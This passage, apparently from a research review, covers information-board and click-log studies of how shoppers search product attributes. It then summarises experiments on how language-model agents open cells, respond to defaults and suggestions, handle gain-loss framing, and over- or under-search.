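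The extra weight wouldn't show up in viewing times either. In the speaker experiment, everyone saw the same product page, and those who had to find the waterproof rating spent 63 seconds on the material, compared with 58 for the others. That difference was not statistically significant and did not explain the change in preference.

### Looking at a fact without using it

Two people can open the same cells for the same length of time and still choose differently. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger (2014), in *Out of sight*, showed this with a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. The choice is between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and one that has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People usually prefer the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

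The researchers gave 127 people problems of this kind, with each number in its own MouselabWEB cell. People chose the certain option 59 percent of the time when the cells described lives saved and 39 percent of the time when they described deaths. The wording changed how people interpreted the numbers, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they opened cells or how long they viewed them.

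The lookups also predicted individual choices poorly. On this board, people who chose the gamble had kept cells open slightly longer (8.8 seconds compared with 7.7), and nothing else in the log predicted the choice. A board this small may be too crude to detect subtle differences. Some eye-tracking research has found that people put more effort into problems described in terms of losses.

Adding two empty cells to the board changed participants' choices. The usual description of the certain option leaves out the 400 people who are not saved, and participants could infer from the empty cells that something was missing. With those cells added, 41 percent chose the certain option under either wording. The wording also had no effect when the researchers filled the extra cells with the missing facts. Each version had different participants, and the last two had only 79 each, so the comparison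 isn't exact. But it suggests that the layout of a board can influence a decision even when the added cells are empty.

The position of information can change where people look without clearly changing what they decide. In the gambling experiment by Kim and colleagues, half the participants saw the amounts above the probabilities and half saw them below. People looked at the upper number about a fifth more often than the lower one, and looked at it first 77 percent of the time. The order had no significant effect on their choices or prices, although a group of 24 is too small to rule out a modest effect.

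### What people say about their choices

Since a log of lookups doesn't record how people combine facts, researchers often ask them. Some have people think aloud while choosing, and others ask them to describe their thinking afterwards. Either method can reveal steps that involve no lookup, such as "too expensive" or "I'd give up some battery life for that camera".

Psychologists have disagreed about how far to trust people's accounts of their own thinking. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little access to their own higher mental processes. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that people can report a good deal if researchers ask during the task or immediately after it. In 1989, Russo, Johnson and Stephens found that people who described a decision afterwards left out steps they had taken and reported steps they hadn't. They also warned that thinking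 aloud can change how well people do the task.

Researchers can check a person's account of how they decided by turning it into a rule and seeing whether the rule makes the same choices. David Larcker and Parker Lessig did this in 1983 with people who had judged the shares of 50 companies. Rules based on their reports matched 84 percent of their decisions, compared with 73 percent for a linear equation.

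The phone study by Reisen and colleagues combined this check with a board. Before choosing, students named and ranked the attributes they wanted to know, and the board contained only those attributes. In the first experiment, when students later described their rules, they saw pictures of five of their finished boards to help them remember.

To check that the rules were personal, the researchers also used each student's rule to predict the other students' choices. It was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the student's own choices. Standard versions of weighted adding were right 55 to 57 percent of the time, and versions of lexicographic choice 47 to 51 percent. The comparison with these standard rules favours the students' own rules, because those included exact cutoffs and personal scores for things like colour, while the standard rules used only each student's ranking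 of the attributes.

Many of the remaining errors may come from inconsistent choices rather than bad descriptions. In the second experiment, the students' rules were right 78 percent of the time when students gave the same answer to a repeated problem, and 40 percent when they didn't. The students were worse at explaining why they had declined all four phones, and their rules predicted only 53 percent of those decisions.

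The descriptions only partly matched the logs. In the first experiment, 30 of 31 students described eliminating phones, and 22 of them also added up scores. Most searched attribute by attribute, which fits elimination. But in two thirds of the trials, students opened at least one more cell for a phone that had already failed their rule. In the second experiment, they looked at about 50 percent more information than their rules required and missed about 18 percent of the required information.

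People may look around a board before settling on a rule, or check a choice they have already made, so the extra lookups don't prove the descriptions wrong. The missing lookups are harder to reconcile with the descriptions, because a student can't have applied a cutoff to a value they never saw.

### From the board to the shop

A board's labels also list the attributes worth considering, which a shop may not do, so someone who would never have thought to check a phone's standby time may open the cell because it's there. Researchers can avoid this prompting by describing a decision only briefly and letting people ask for whatever else they want to know. When Oswald Huber and colleagues did this with risky decisions in 1997, people often showed no interest in probabilities. On the disease board, which had a cell for every probability, people opened those cells almost as often as the ones with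 outcomes.

Reisen and colleagues directly tested whether seeing a list changes how many attributes people choose. Students who had to name attributes from memory chose 5.1 on average, and those who could then add more from a list of 33 chose 6.3. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with about 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Most purchases on information boards are also hypothetical, so participants don't have to pay for the product or use it. Many experiments require them to choose something, which excludes the most common outcome of online shopping, leaving without buying. When students could decline to buy, they did so about 30 percent of the time. In real online shops, people leave without buying more than 95 percent of the time, according to a 2004 study that Reisen and colleagues cite.

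Information boards may have become more realistic since people began to shop online. *Measuring Consumers' Information Acquisition and Decision Behavior With the Computer-Based Information-Display-Matrix* argues that earlier criticism of the boards should be reconsidered because technology and shopping habits have changed. Researchers can now give a board the layout of a real shop, adapt it to each buyer and make the choice matter more. The article also reports survey results suggesting that the wish to make a good impression distorts people's behaviour on a board less than their answers in face-to-face interviews. For example, a shopper might tell an interviewer that they always check where their food comes from, but not open that cell when using a board.

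An online shop usually shows a photograph, brand name, price and customer rating at once, and puts other details further down the page or behind a link. An information board that hides every fact equally makes the price as hard to find as the warranty. To imitate a particular shop, a researcher would have to leave visible whatever that shop displays at once and hide only what its customers have to look for.

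## Search records from online shoppers

Many online shops have a comparison table much like an information board, with products in the columns and specifications in the rows. If the shop hides each value until the shopper clicks on it and logs the clicks, it gets the same kind of record as a laboratory, but from people shopping for themselves. A large electronics retailer, whose name is confidential, did this for 50 hours over one weekend. Mintz, Currim and Jeliazkov (2013), in *Information Processing Pattern and Propensity to Buy*, analysed the clicks of 895 shoppers.

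Each shopper picked a price range and then saw three products with eleven rows of closed cells. The model names and prices were visible from the start. Clicking a cell opened it, and each product had a "Customize and Buy" button below it. The shoppers didn't know that anyone would study their clicks.

### What a working shop can't control

The shoppers visited the site and used the board on their own initiative, and the analysis includes only those who opened at least two cells. Of these, 48 percent pressed the buy button, an unusually high share for an online shop. The button led to a page for customizing and ordering the product, and the researchers had no access to completed orders, so some of the people who pressed it may not have bought anything.

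Because the price was always visible, the log has no record of who considered it. The hidden attributes may also have gained some influence from being hidden, as the missing facts did in Kim and Hedgcock's experiments.

A shop's products are also not designed to reveal preferences. In the retailer's most expensive range, six of the eleven hidden rows had the same value for all three products.

Field data need cleaning too. In *Multiattribute Search*, a study of an online used-car seller, Gardete and Hunter (2024) removed visits that lasted only a few seconds, because these probably came from people who had opened the site by mistake or from programs collecting its content.

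### Three decisions in one model

In *A Model for Inferring Market Preferences from Online Retail Product Information Matrices*, Gilbride, Currim and colleagues (2016) used the same clicks to estimate how much each attribute mattered. They focused on 136 shoppers in the most expensive range, who opened an average of 11.5 of the 33 cells. Of these shoppers, 7 percent opened all the cells and 43 percent pressed the buy button.

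When the researchers estimated weights from only the final choices and the opened cells, no attribute's weight differed reliably from zero. In *Information Accessed or Information Available*, Currim, Mintz and Siddarth (2015) had also estimated preferences from the cells people opened. Gilbride and colleagues object that shoppers don't open cells at random, so a model that ignores why they opened them gives biased weights.

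Their own model therefore predicts which cell a shopper opens next, when the shopper stops, and which product the shopper buys, if any. Each product has a score *V*, the weighted total of its attributes plus a constant for its name and price. Leaving without buying scores zero. The shopper's prospects at any moment are

*S* = ln(sum of e^*V* over the three products and not buying)

The researchers tried two ways of valuing a closed cell. One is the average *S* after opening it minus the current *S*, a version of the value-of-information calculation. The other is simpler:

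value of a cell = *S* if the cell holds the best value the shopper expects − *S* if it holds the worst

Suppose a shopper can buy headphone A, which scores 1, headphone B, which scores 0, or neither, and either battery cell could raise or lower its product's score by 1. The simpler formula gives 2.24 − 1.10 = 1.14 for A's cell and 1.86 − 1.41 = 0.45 for B's, so the shopper is more likely to open A's cell first. The shopper tends to keep opening cells while the highest value among the closed cells exceeds a fixed threshold, then makes a choice, and is more likely to choose a product with a higher score.

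A third version subtracts a penalty for each step between the last opened cell and the next one.

The model also has to give unopened cells some value. If the batteries last 20, 30 and 45 hours, a shopper who hasn't looked might assume the average of about 32 hours, leave battery life out of the score, or expect some other figure. In the last case, the model estimates that figure from clicks and choices. For one attribute of the retailer's products, an unopened cell added 4.55 to the score and each unit was worth 0.337, so shoppers apparently expected 4.55 / 0.337 = 13.5 units.

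The table shows how well each combination predicted the clicks and choices of 26 shoppers set aside for testing. Scores closer to zero are better.

| How shoppers value a closed cell | Unopened cells get the real average | Unopened cells ignored | Expected value inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | −957 | −949 | not tested |
| Best minus worst | −920 | −801 | −800 |
| Best minus worst, with distance penalty | −663 | −608 | −599 |

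Inferring what shoppers expected worked best in this range and the two cheaper ones, but only slightly better than ignoring unopened cells. Assuming that shoppers knew the real average worked clearly worse.

The attribute weights are less reliable than the predictions. When the model with the distance penalty ignored unopened cells, all seven yes-or-no attributes had weights between 1.5 and 1.7. When it inferred expectations, the weights ranged from 1.3 to 6.2, and the five highest were for the five attributes that were identical on all three products. These attributes may affect whether people buy at all. But because their values don't vary, the model can estimate their weights only from who opened the cells and what they did next, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumption that people open what they care about.

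The model predicted the right product for nine of the ten test shoppers who pressed the buy button. It also put the chance of buying above 50% for four of the 16 who didn't press it. Gilbride and colleagues suggest that a retailer could send such shoppers a follow-up offer, but they didn't test whether that would work.

### Does the search pattern predict a purchase?

Mintz and colleagues expected people who read about one product at a time to buy more often. Comparing products attribute by attribute draws attention to what each one lacks, which could make it harder to commit. Of the 594 shoppers with a positive Payne's index, meaning they searched mostly product by product, 53 percent pressed the buy button, compared with 39 percent of the 284 with a negative index.

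However, random clicking on a board of this shape gives an average index of +0.67, so a positive index doesn't show that a shopper searched alternative-wise. Some of the shoppers whom the researchers classed as alternative-wise scored below that average. Shoppers with higher scores still bought more often, since everyone used a board of the same shape. The researchers got the same result with 17 other versions of the index, including some that gave late clicks more weight, but none corrected for the board's shape.

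Search patterns may predict purchases without causing them. Someone who arrives wanting a particular product might open only that product's column, to check for drawbacks, and then buy it. To allow for such hidden differences, Mintz and colleagues estimated two equations together:

search tendency = 0.96 − 0.79 × high price + error

buying tendency = −0.22 + 0.27 × search tendency + error

"High price" is 1 for products above $999 and 0 for cheaper ones. A shopper presses the button when the buying tendency is above zero. Search tendency works like Payne's index but has no upper or lower limit, so it can differ between two people who both score +1 on Payne's index. The errors can be correlated because a factor such as product experience may affect both searching and buying.

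The 0.27 estimate for the effect of search on buying depends on leaving price out of the second equation. This amounts to assuming that a high price discourages buying only by changing how people search, but expensive products may be harder to sell however people search. The published estimates imply that among shoppers in the same price group, the link between search and buying is about 0.09, a third as large. A retailer could use the search pattern as one clue to who will buy, but the study gives little reason to think that making people read one product at a time would increase sales.

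Only 11 percent of shoppers first compared products by attribute and then examined them one by one, the sequence that theories of two-stage choice predict. The share was the same among shoppers who bought something.

### Estimating preferences from eye movements

Researchers can also infer preferences from what people look at when every cell is open. In *A Bounded Rationality Model of Information Search and Choice in Preference Measurement*, Yang, Toubia and de Jong (2015) tracked the eyes of 70 people as they answered 20 questions, each offering four Dell laptops described by six attributes. One randomly chosen participant received a laptop based on their answers, plus the rest of an €800 budget.

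If someone picks a laptop with a fast processor and a large hard drive, repeated looks at the processor row suggest that the processor mattered more. The model captures this by estimating the preferences that best explain both the eye movements and the choices. It builds on the short-sighted rule that Gabaix and colleagues tested, adding terms for tiredness and the distance between cells.

It also allows for forgetting, since people returned to 62 percent of the cells they had looked at. Each attribute had four possible values. After *n* looks at a cell, the model puts the person's belief in the true value at

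e^(3*n*) / (3 + e^(3*n*))

This is 25 percent before the first look, 87 percent after one and more than 99 percent after two.

Yang and colleagues tested the eye-tracking model on each person's last four choices. After eight questions, it predicted these about as well as a standard model based on choices alone did after twelve. After twelve questions, it matched what the standard model achieved after sixteen. Eye tracking therefore saved about four questions per person, though its advantage shrank as the number of questions grew.

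A version of the model that used only the cells people had seen to explain each choice predicted worse than the standard model, which assumes that people read everything. If a person skips the antivirus row, the question gives that version no information about antivirus software. The full model can treat the skipped row as a sign that antivirus software matters little to them.

Shi, Wedel and Pieters (2013), in *Information acquisition during online decision-making*, used eye movements to study how people switch between reading by product and reading by attribute. People switched often, typically after only two or three products or attributes.

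### Do people look where looking is worth most?

Gilbride's and Yang's models estimate preferences by assuming that people tend to look where they gain the most from looking. But people also tend to look at cells near the one they just viewed. In the laptop study, the odds that someone would look at a cell next fell to about a third when it was one row further away. In the electronics shop, each step across to another product cut the odds to 43 percent, and each step up or down to another attribute cut them to 67 percent. Adding distance to the shop model improved its predictions more than changing how it treated unopened cells.

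Yang and colleagues tested whether value still mattered after accounting for distance. They compared their full model with one in which people consider distance and tiredness when deciding where to look, but not how a look could improve their choice. The full model predicted better, making the looks and choice in an average question about nine times as probable, by a rough calculation from its fit. Over more than a thousand questions, that is clear evidence that value matters, but the gain per look is modest because people saw about 17 different cells in a typical question.

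Gilbride and colleagues didn't test a model based on distance alone. They tested a random-clicking model, which scored −1,060, but it assumed a 50 percent chance of stopping after every cell. Real shoppers opened more than eleven cells on average, so this stopping rule probably accounts for roughly 100 points of the random model's poor score.

The formula that fitted best, best minus worst, can also overvalue information that wouldn't affect the purchase. Suppose headphone A is so far ahead that nothing in its battery cell could change the shopper's choice. Opening the cell is then worth almost nothing to the decision, but the formula still gives it a high value because A's score could move a lot. The formula favours whichever product is ahead, so its success may mean that shoppers look at products they already like. Hutchinson and Lu (2019), in *Information Search within a Webpage*, build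 this idea into their model of online shopping, where people move their eyes according to how attractive something on the page is and how much effort it takes to look there.

The order of the rows causes a similar difficulty. In the electronics shop, 89 percent of shoppers opened at least one cell in the top row, and 40 percent opened one in the tenth. The retailer may have put the most important attributes first, or shoppers may have started at the top. Everyone in a price range saw the same order, so the log doesn't show which explanation is right. Shuffling the rows for each visitor would have separated the two. Position can't fully explain which rows people look at, because on the sample screen from the laptop study, price is in the bottom row, and it drew 18 percent of looks, about twice as many as either of the two rows above it.

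The layout can also change what people buy. In *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, Levav, Heitmann and colleagues varied the order in which customers chose the features of made-to-measure suits and new cars. The order affected which suit people designed and how much they spent on a car, because it changed how often they accepted the seller's preselected option. Preferences estimated from one layout may therefore be wrong for another.

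The effect on customers can be small. Gardete and Antill (2020), in *Guiding Consumers through Lemons and Peaches*, used a model of search at an online used-car seller to estimate what would happen if the site emphasized different features of the cars. The estimates ranged from a 0.4 percent loss to a 2.5 percent gain for customers, and from a 1.9 percent loss to an 11.3 percent gain for the seller. Gardete and Antill also found no evidence that customers were short-sighted about what they could learn, which conflicts with the laptop and electronics models' assumption that people plan only one look ahead.

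## Experiments in which language models choose what to open

Eye tracking can't be used on a language model that works with text, but the model can use an information board written out as text. Psychological tests of language models go back at least to GPT-3. In 2023, Binz and Schulz gave it a set of tasks, some of which involved searching for information. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, write that GPT-3 behaved much like people on several of the tasks.

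The closest match to a human board experiment is in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* by Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025). They gave eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the basket game that Callaway and colleagues had used to study nudges.

### A board made of text

Each basket in the game holds several kinds of prize, and each kind is worth a fixed number of points. The cells hide how many prizes of each kind a basket contains, which is 5 on average and never more than 10. The prize values always add up to 30, so an average basket is worth 150 points. Cherep and colleagues wrote the board as a text table with a question mark in every closed cell. This is one of the boards from their instructions, as it would look after a player had opened the five cells in row D:

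| Prizes | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Basket 4 | Basket 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 points | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| B: 1 point | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| C: 6 points | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| D: 16 points | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| E: 4 points | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The model opens a cell by calling the function "reveal" with the letter of a prize and the number of a basket. The program then puts the cell's value in the table and adds the cost, which was 2 points per cell in most of the experiments. The model calls "select" to make its choice and end the game. In some games, it can also call a third function to accept or decline a recommended basket.

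At that price, a player's choice of cells matters a lot. The five baskets on this board are worth 125, 155, 140, 169 and 182 points, so a random pick earns 154 on average. Opening row D costs 10 points and leaves baskets 4 and 5 tied, so picking one of them at random earns an average of 165.5 after costs. Opening all of basket 1 also costs 10 points but shows only that basket 1 is poor, and a random pick from the other four earns an average of 151.5 after costs. Opening the whole board reveals the best basket but costs 50 points, which leaves 132.

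The models got nearly the same instructions as the people in the original experiments, including a quiz and two practice games, and the researchers compared the models with people on matched games. They used up to three prompts per model and ran at least 300 games per experiment for each prompt. One prompt gave the plain game, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third included examples of games that people had played. They didn't use the third prompt with GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

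### Looking at almost nothing, or at almost everything

GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always chose a basket without opening any cells. GPT-4o Mini opened a large number, often a multiple of five, and Cherep and colleagues infer from this that it was uncovering entire rows or columns. The number of cells opened can't show which, but Payne's index could, since it would be −1 for rows and +1 for columns.

The table shows average earnings in the experiment with recommended baskets, which the researchers call defaults. Random play earns 150 points and perfect play earns about 184.

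| Player | Points without a default | Points with a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163.0 | 178.3 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 159.6 | 175.6 |
| o3-Mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 151.1 | 177.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.5 | 179.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |

Without a default, the top four models did about as well as people. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which didn't look anything up, earned roughly what it would have earned by guessing. GPT-4o Mini did worse than guessing because its lookups cost more than it gained from better choices.

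Most of the better models also opened more cells than people did. This may be reasonable, because each lookup takes a person time and attention as well as points, while a model loses only points. A model that weighed these losses perfectly against the benefits of looking would therefore open more cells than an equally sensible person.

Averaged over many games, people opened cells evenly across the board, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the columns on the left. The models therefore learned more about the first baskets than the last, although a basket's position is unrelated to its contents. On boards with five baskets and five prizes, Claude 3 Haiku also favoured the diagonal. A player who opens prize A's cell in basket 1, then prize B's in basket 2, and so on, never sees two baskets' values for the same prize. Payne's index leaves out diagonal moves, so it would not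 detect this pattern.

Cherep and colleagues compared how many cells people and models opened using a statistic called *D*, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If people opened three cells or fewer in 70 percent of games and a model did so in 20 percent, *D* would be at least 0.5. *D* doesn't measure the direction of the difference. In an experiment that made some cells cheaper to open, *D* was 0.98 for Claude 3 Haiku, which opened almost no cells, and 0.89 for GPT-4o Mini, which opened far too many.

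Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually made little difference to these numbers. Including twelve human games in the prompt helped some models, and in one experiment the number of cells GPT-4o opened was no longer significantly different from people's. But the researchers picked only games in which the person opened at least one cell, so the examples may have led the models to open cells more often than people do.

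### Defaults, suggestions and cheaper cells

When the game recommended a basket, people ended up with it 88 percent of the time. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo took it 99 percent of the time. Cherep and colleagues call the models hypersensitive because people are already sensitive to defaults.

However, taking the default was a good strategy in this game. The recommended basket had the most prizes, and the instructions explained that it would pay the most if all prizes were equally valuable. Players who accepted it at once benefited from this free information without paying for any lookups. That is why the models earned slightly more than people when there was a default, and why four of the models have identical scores. The experiment shows that these models readily accept a recommendation, but not that they would accept a worthless one.

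Unless its prompt included human games, Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the default, a recommended basket, when first offered it. Yet over all the prompts, it ended up with that basket about nine times out of ten. Someone who saw only the final choices, and not the log, would think it had simply accepted the recommendation. It earned about 4 points less than the models that accepted immediately, which is the amount deducted for two lookups.

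Suggestions lowered the models' scores more. In some games the program picked one of six baskets at random before the player had opened anything, and revealed the basket's highest number of prizes for free. People chose this basket 37 percent of the time, while the models chose it from 62 percent of the time (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 99 percent (Claude 3 Haiku). People earned about 172 points in these games, and no model earned more than 159. GPT-4o had earned 171 without a suggestion, so its score fell by at least 12 points with one.

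When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, the models no longer all showed the same tendency. People switched to the suggested basket 34 percent of the time. Most models switched more often, but Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only 13 percent of the time and o3-Mini 15 percent.

In a third experiment, cells normally cost 3 points, but those for one randomly selected prize cost 1. People opened one of the discounted cells first in 81 percent of games, compared with 98 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 93 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88 percent for o3-Mini. Starting with a discounted cell makes sense if the prize is valuable, but if that prize is worth 2 points and another is worth 18, the cell can hardly change the choice. People opened fewer of the discounted cells in such cases than these three models did, so they seem to have given more weight to how useful a cell's information would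 be.

### What newer models do with a default

All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and current models are much more capable. No published study appears to have rerun the basket game with newer models, so its lookup results describe how older models behaved. Researchers have tested how newer models respond to defaults, but in a different setting.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shop in a simulated grocery store. The agent bought one product in each of six categories, and in some runs the store had already selected one. A follow-up by Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), *Nudging Decision Models*, estimated that agents kept the preselected product 92 percent of the time without reasoning and 86 percent of the time with a lot of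 reasoning. Reasoning instead raised the share of agents that followed a label about customer satisfaction, from 96 to 98 percent.

The follow-up tested three "decision models", which pick from a list of options without writing any text. They chose a product at least 97.5 percent of the time when the store preselected it, compared with 47 to 49 percent when the store preselected nothing. Kaltenpoth and colleagues preselected one product of each pair in half of the runs and the other product in the rest, so the default carried no information about quality, which makes the follow-up a cleaner test of a surface cue than the basket game. However, keeping the default does no harm if a buyer has expressed no preference between the two products. The store also had no hidden cells, so neither experiment can show whether an agent would check a stated attribute before accepting a default.

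### Choosing all the cards before reading any

Chandramouli and Gernand ran a newer experiment in which models chose what to read. The problems resembled one about a disease that threatens 600 people, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are worded as gains or as losses. The scenarios covered an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, the safe option saved a third of what was at risk, and the risky option could save everything or nothing.

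Seven cards gave further details about the two options: cost, benefits, timing, reliability, worst case, side effects and who is affected. The limit on how many cards a model could open was 0, 2, 3 or 4. Each card described both options, so the record shows which attributes a model asked for but not whether it preferred to read about one option at a time. Six models made 11,519 choices, and 198 students made choices in the original four scenarios.

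The researchers measured the effect of wording as

framing gap = % choosing the safe option under gain wording − % choosing it under loss wording

With no cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100 percent of the time under gain wording and 38 percent under loss wording, a gap of 62 points. These are the gaps for all six models, from the comparison that gives every scenario equal weight under both wordings:

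| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

All the gaps were smaller with two cards than with none, but only two of the 18 gaps with cards were reliably below the 10-point threshold the researchers had set in a written plan. These were the gaps for Qwen3 at two cards and GPT-4.1 at four. For Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew again as the limit rose from two cards to four.

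Reading more may make models less sensitive to wording, but the drop could also come from the changes in prompt and procedure between no cards and two. Without cards, the model answers immediately, while with cards it first names the ones it wants and answers in a second step. The extra step might reduce sensitivity whatever is on the cards.

Most of the cards also count against the gamble, with details such as delays or unknown side effects. Without cards, the models already chose the safe option 83 to 100 percent of the time under gain wording, so safe choices had little room to increase there and plenty under loss wording. With two cards, GPT-4o's safe choices rose from 59 to 84 percent under loss wording and stayed at 99 or 100 percent under gain wording. The gap between the two wordings would have shrunk like this even if GPT-4o were as sensitive to wording as before.

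The push towards safety can't explain the results for GPT-4o-mini, whose safe choices under loss wording fell from 60 percent when it could open two cards to 34 percent when it could open four. At the higher limit, it more often opened the benefits card, the only one that gives an advantage of the gamble. That may not explain the drop, because GPT-4.1 also opened the card more often and its gap shrank.

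Much of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one version of the outbreak scenario, which stated that 400 people would die for certain. Without the outbreak scenarios, the gap with cards was at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and 3 points for GPT-4o. The outbreak closely resembles a famous textbook problem, so the models may have been repeating a pattern from their training data. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested only models that answer without reasoning first. Ge and colleagues had found earlier in 2026 that this kind of wording had little effect on reasoning models.

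### A shopping list compared with a search

The models opened nearly every card they were allowed, averaging 2.00 at the two-card limit and at least 3.98 at the four-card limit. Cards were free for the models, and a model that named none was asked again, though this was rare. The students could also open up to four cards, but they opened all four in only 44 percent of their decisions and one or none in 41 percent.

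The procedure also differed. A model had to name all its cards in one reply, before seeing what any of them contained. The students opened and read one card at a time, so they could stop if the worst-case card settled the matter. The models' choices therefore show their priorities, but not when they would have stopped or whether reading one card would have changed which they opened next.

The choices still give useful information about each model's priorities. When it could choose two cards, GPT-4.1 chose reliability 92 percent of the time, worst case 89 percent of the time, and cost almost never. Llama 4 Maverick also chose worst case nearly always, but it chose benefits more often than reliability.

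Students who had opened at most one card chose the safe option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording. Those who had opened more showed no clear difference. This is weak evidence that reading reduced the effect of wording in people, because the students decided how much to read. They also saw the two gain-worded scenarios first, and by the other two they were opening fewer cards and may have been getting tired.

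### Searching too much and too little

In the basket game, GPT-3.5 Turbo looked at too little information and GPT-4o Mini looked at too much. Experiments with other tasks have found both problems, sometimes in the same model.

*ChatShop* (Chen, Wiseman and Dhingra, 2024) tested an agent that helped a shopper who had a specific product in mind but at first named only its type, such as "shirt". The agent could ask up to five questions before recommending a product. GPT-4 scored 48.8 out of 100 when it couldn't ask anything, 49.7 when it could, and 80.1 when it had the full description from the start. It was often overconfident and recommended a product based on partial information. When Chen and colleagues made it use all five questions, its score rose to 63.0.

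Studies from 2026 more often report too much searching, though mostly in answering factual questions rather than choosing products. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.620 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough, about 70 percent too many. The researchers counted a search as unnecessary if the model would have answered correctly without it. This standard is strict because a model has no sure way to determine whether its answer is right. Similarly, a shopper who checks one more specification hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it doesn't affect the choice.

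A fairer test is to make each search reduce the reward, then calculate whether searching was worthwhile. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reports such a test with a small model, Qwen3-8B. In one task, a prize is in one of three boxes, and every box the model checks before choosing shrinks the prize by a fixed factor. Suppose the boxes have a 60, 30 and 10 percent chance of holding the prize. If each check leaves 80 percent of the prize, checking the likeliest boxes until the prize is located earns 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.74 of its original value on average, while guessing at once earns 0.60. If each check leaves only half, guessing at once is better, because checking the first box and then guessing earns only 0.45.

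In 94 percent of games, Qwen3-8B followed the policy that the researchers had calculated to be best, but only when the prompt stated the chances and the model could reason before acting. When either condition was missing, it did so in 23 percent of games or fewer. The model could evidently do the calculation, but it didn't work out the chances for itself.

The model did worse on factual questions, where it had to judge its own chance of being right. Looking something up cut the points for a correct answer to between 10 and 65 percent of the full amount. Without reasoning, the model looked things up 97.7 percent of the time, and almost always did so regardless of the size of the cut. It averaged 0.244 points per question, barely more than the 0.226 it would have scored by never looking anything up. With reasoning, it looked things up 61 percent of the time and averaged 0.283 points, but it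 still adjusted only weakly to the size of the cut.

A model may also keep searching after judging the results useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant paragraphs. The agents whose judgments they recorded called these results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and stopped to answer only one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

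The researchers wanted to know what makes an agent stop, which is hard to tell from the number of searches. An agent that always stops after six searches and one that stops when the evidence runs out can produce the same log. They therefore compared decisions at the same step:

Δ = P(stop, if every result so far was useless) − P(stop, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

An agent that responds to a run of useless results should have a positive Δ. Δ ranged from −0.02 to −0.11 for the four open models when they acted on their own. Telling the smaller ones how many actions they had left mostly made them wait until the last action. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from eight actions to sixteen, these models made about twice as many searches with a broken tool without getting more answers right. Similarly, a model in the card experiment that opens four cards when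 the limit is four may be responding to the limit rather than to any need for a fourth card.

Reasoning led to the opposite problem in one of the models, Qwen3-32B, which stopped using the tool too soon. When the tool was broken throughout, the model answered from memory on 97 percent of questions with reasoning on, compared with 11 percent without it. But when the tool started working again after two failures, the model with reasoning on still answered 47 percent of questions before seeing a real result.

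Deducting points for searches didn't solve the problem either. When each search lost 0.05 points and each correct answer earned 1 point, the smaller models still waited for the deadline, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of what it had found. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that decided when to stop based partly on the evidence without being prompted. Even so, it used its whole allowance on 45 percent of the questions where a rule of stopping after five useless results would have ended the search.

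## Experiments that vary visible product cues for AI shoppers

A log of lookups records which facts a model retrieved, but not which of them influenced its choice. To measure influence, researchers usually show the model every fact, rather than hiding each one until the model retrieves it, as an information board does. They then change one feature at random and see how often the choice changes.

Suppose a model chooses many times between two similar pairs of headphones, A and B, and A carries a "best seller" badge in randomly chosen trials. If the model buys A 50 percent of the time without the badge and 80 percent of the time with it, the badge has raised A's share by 30 percentage points. A's sound or price can't explain the difference, because A was the same product throughout.

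Consumer researchers have long used a similar method, conjoint analysis, to work out how much each product attribute matters to people. According to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), people in early versions rated complete products one at a time. In a later version, they chose between products, which is closer to real shopping.

The method's weakness is that it doesn't record what the model inspected. If changing the headphones' weight never affects the purchase, the model may have overlooked the weight or read it and given it no importance.

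### Two products in two browser tabs

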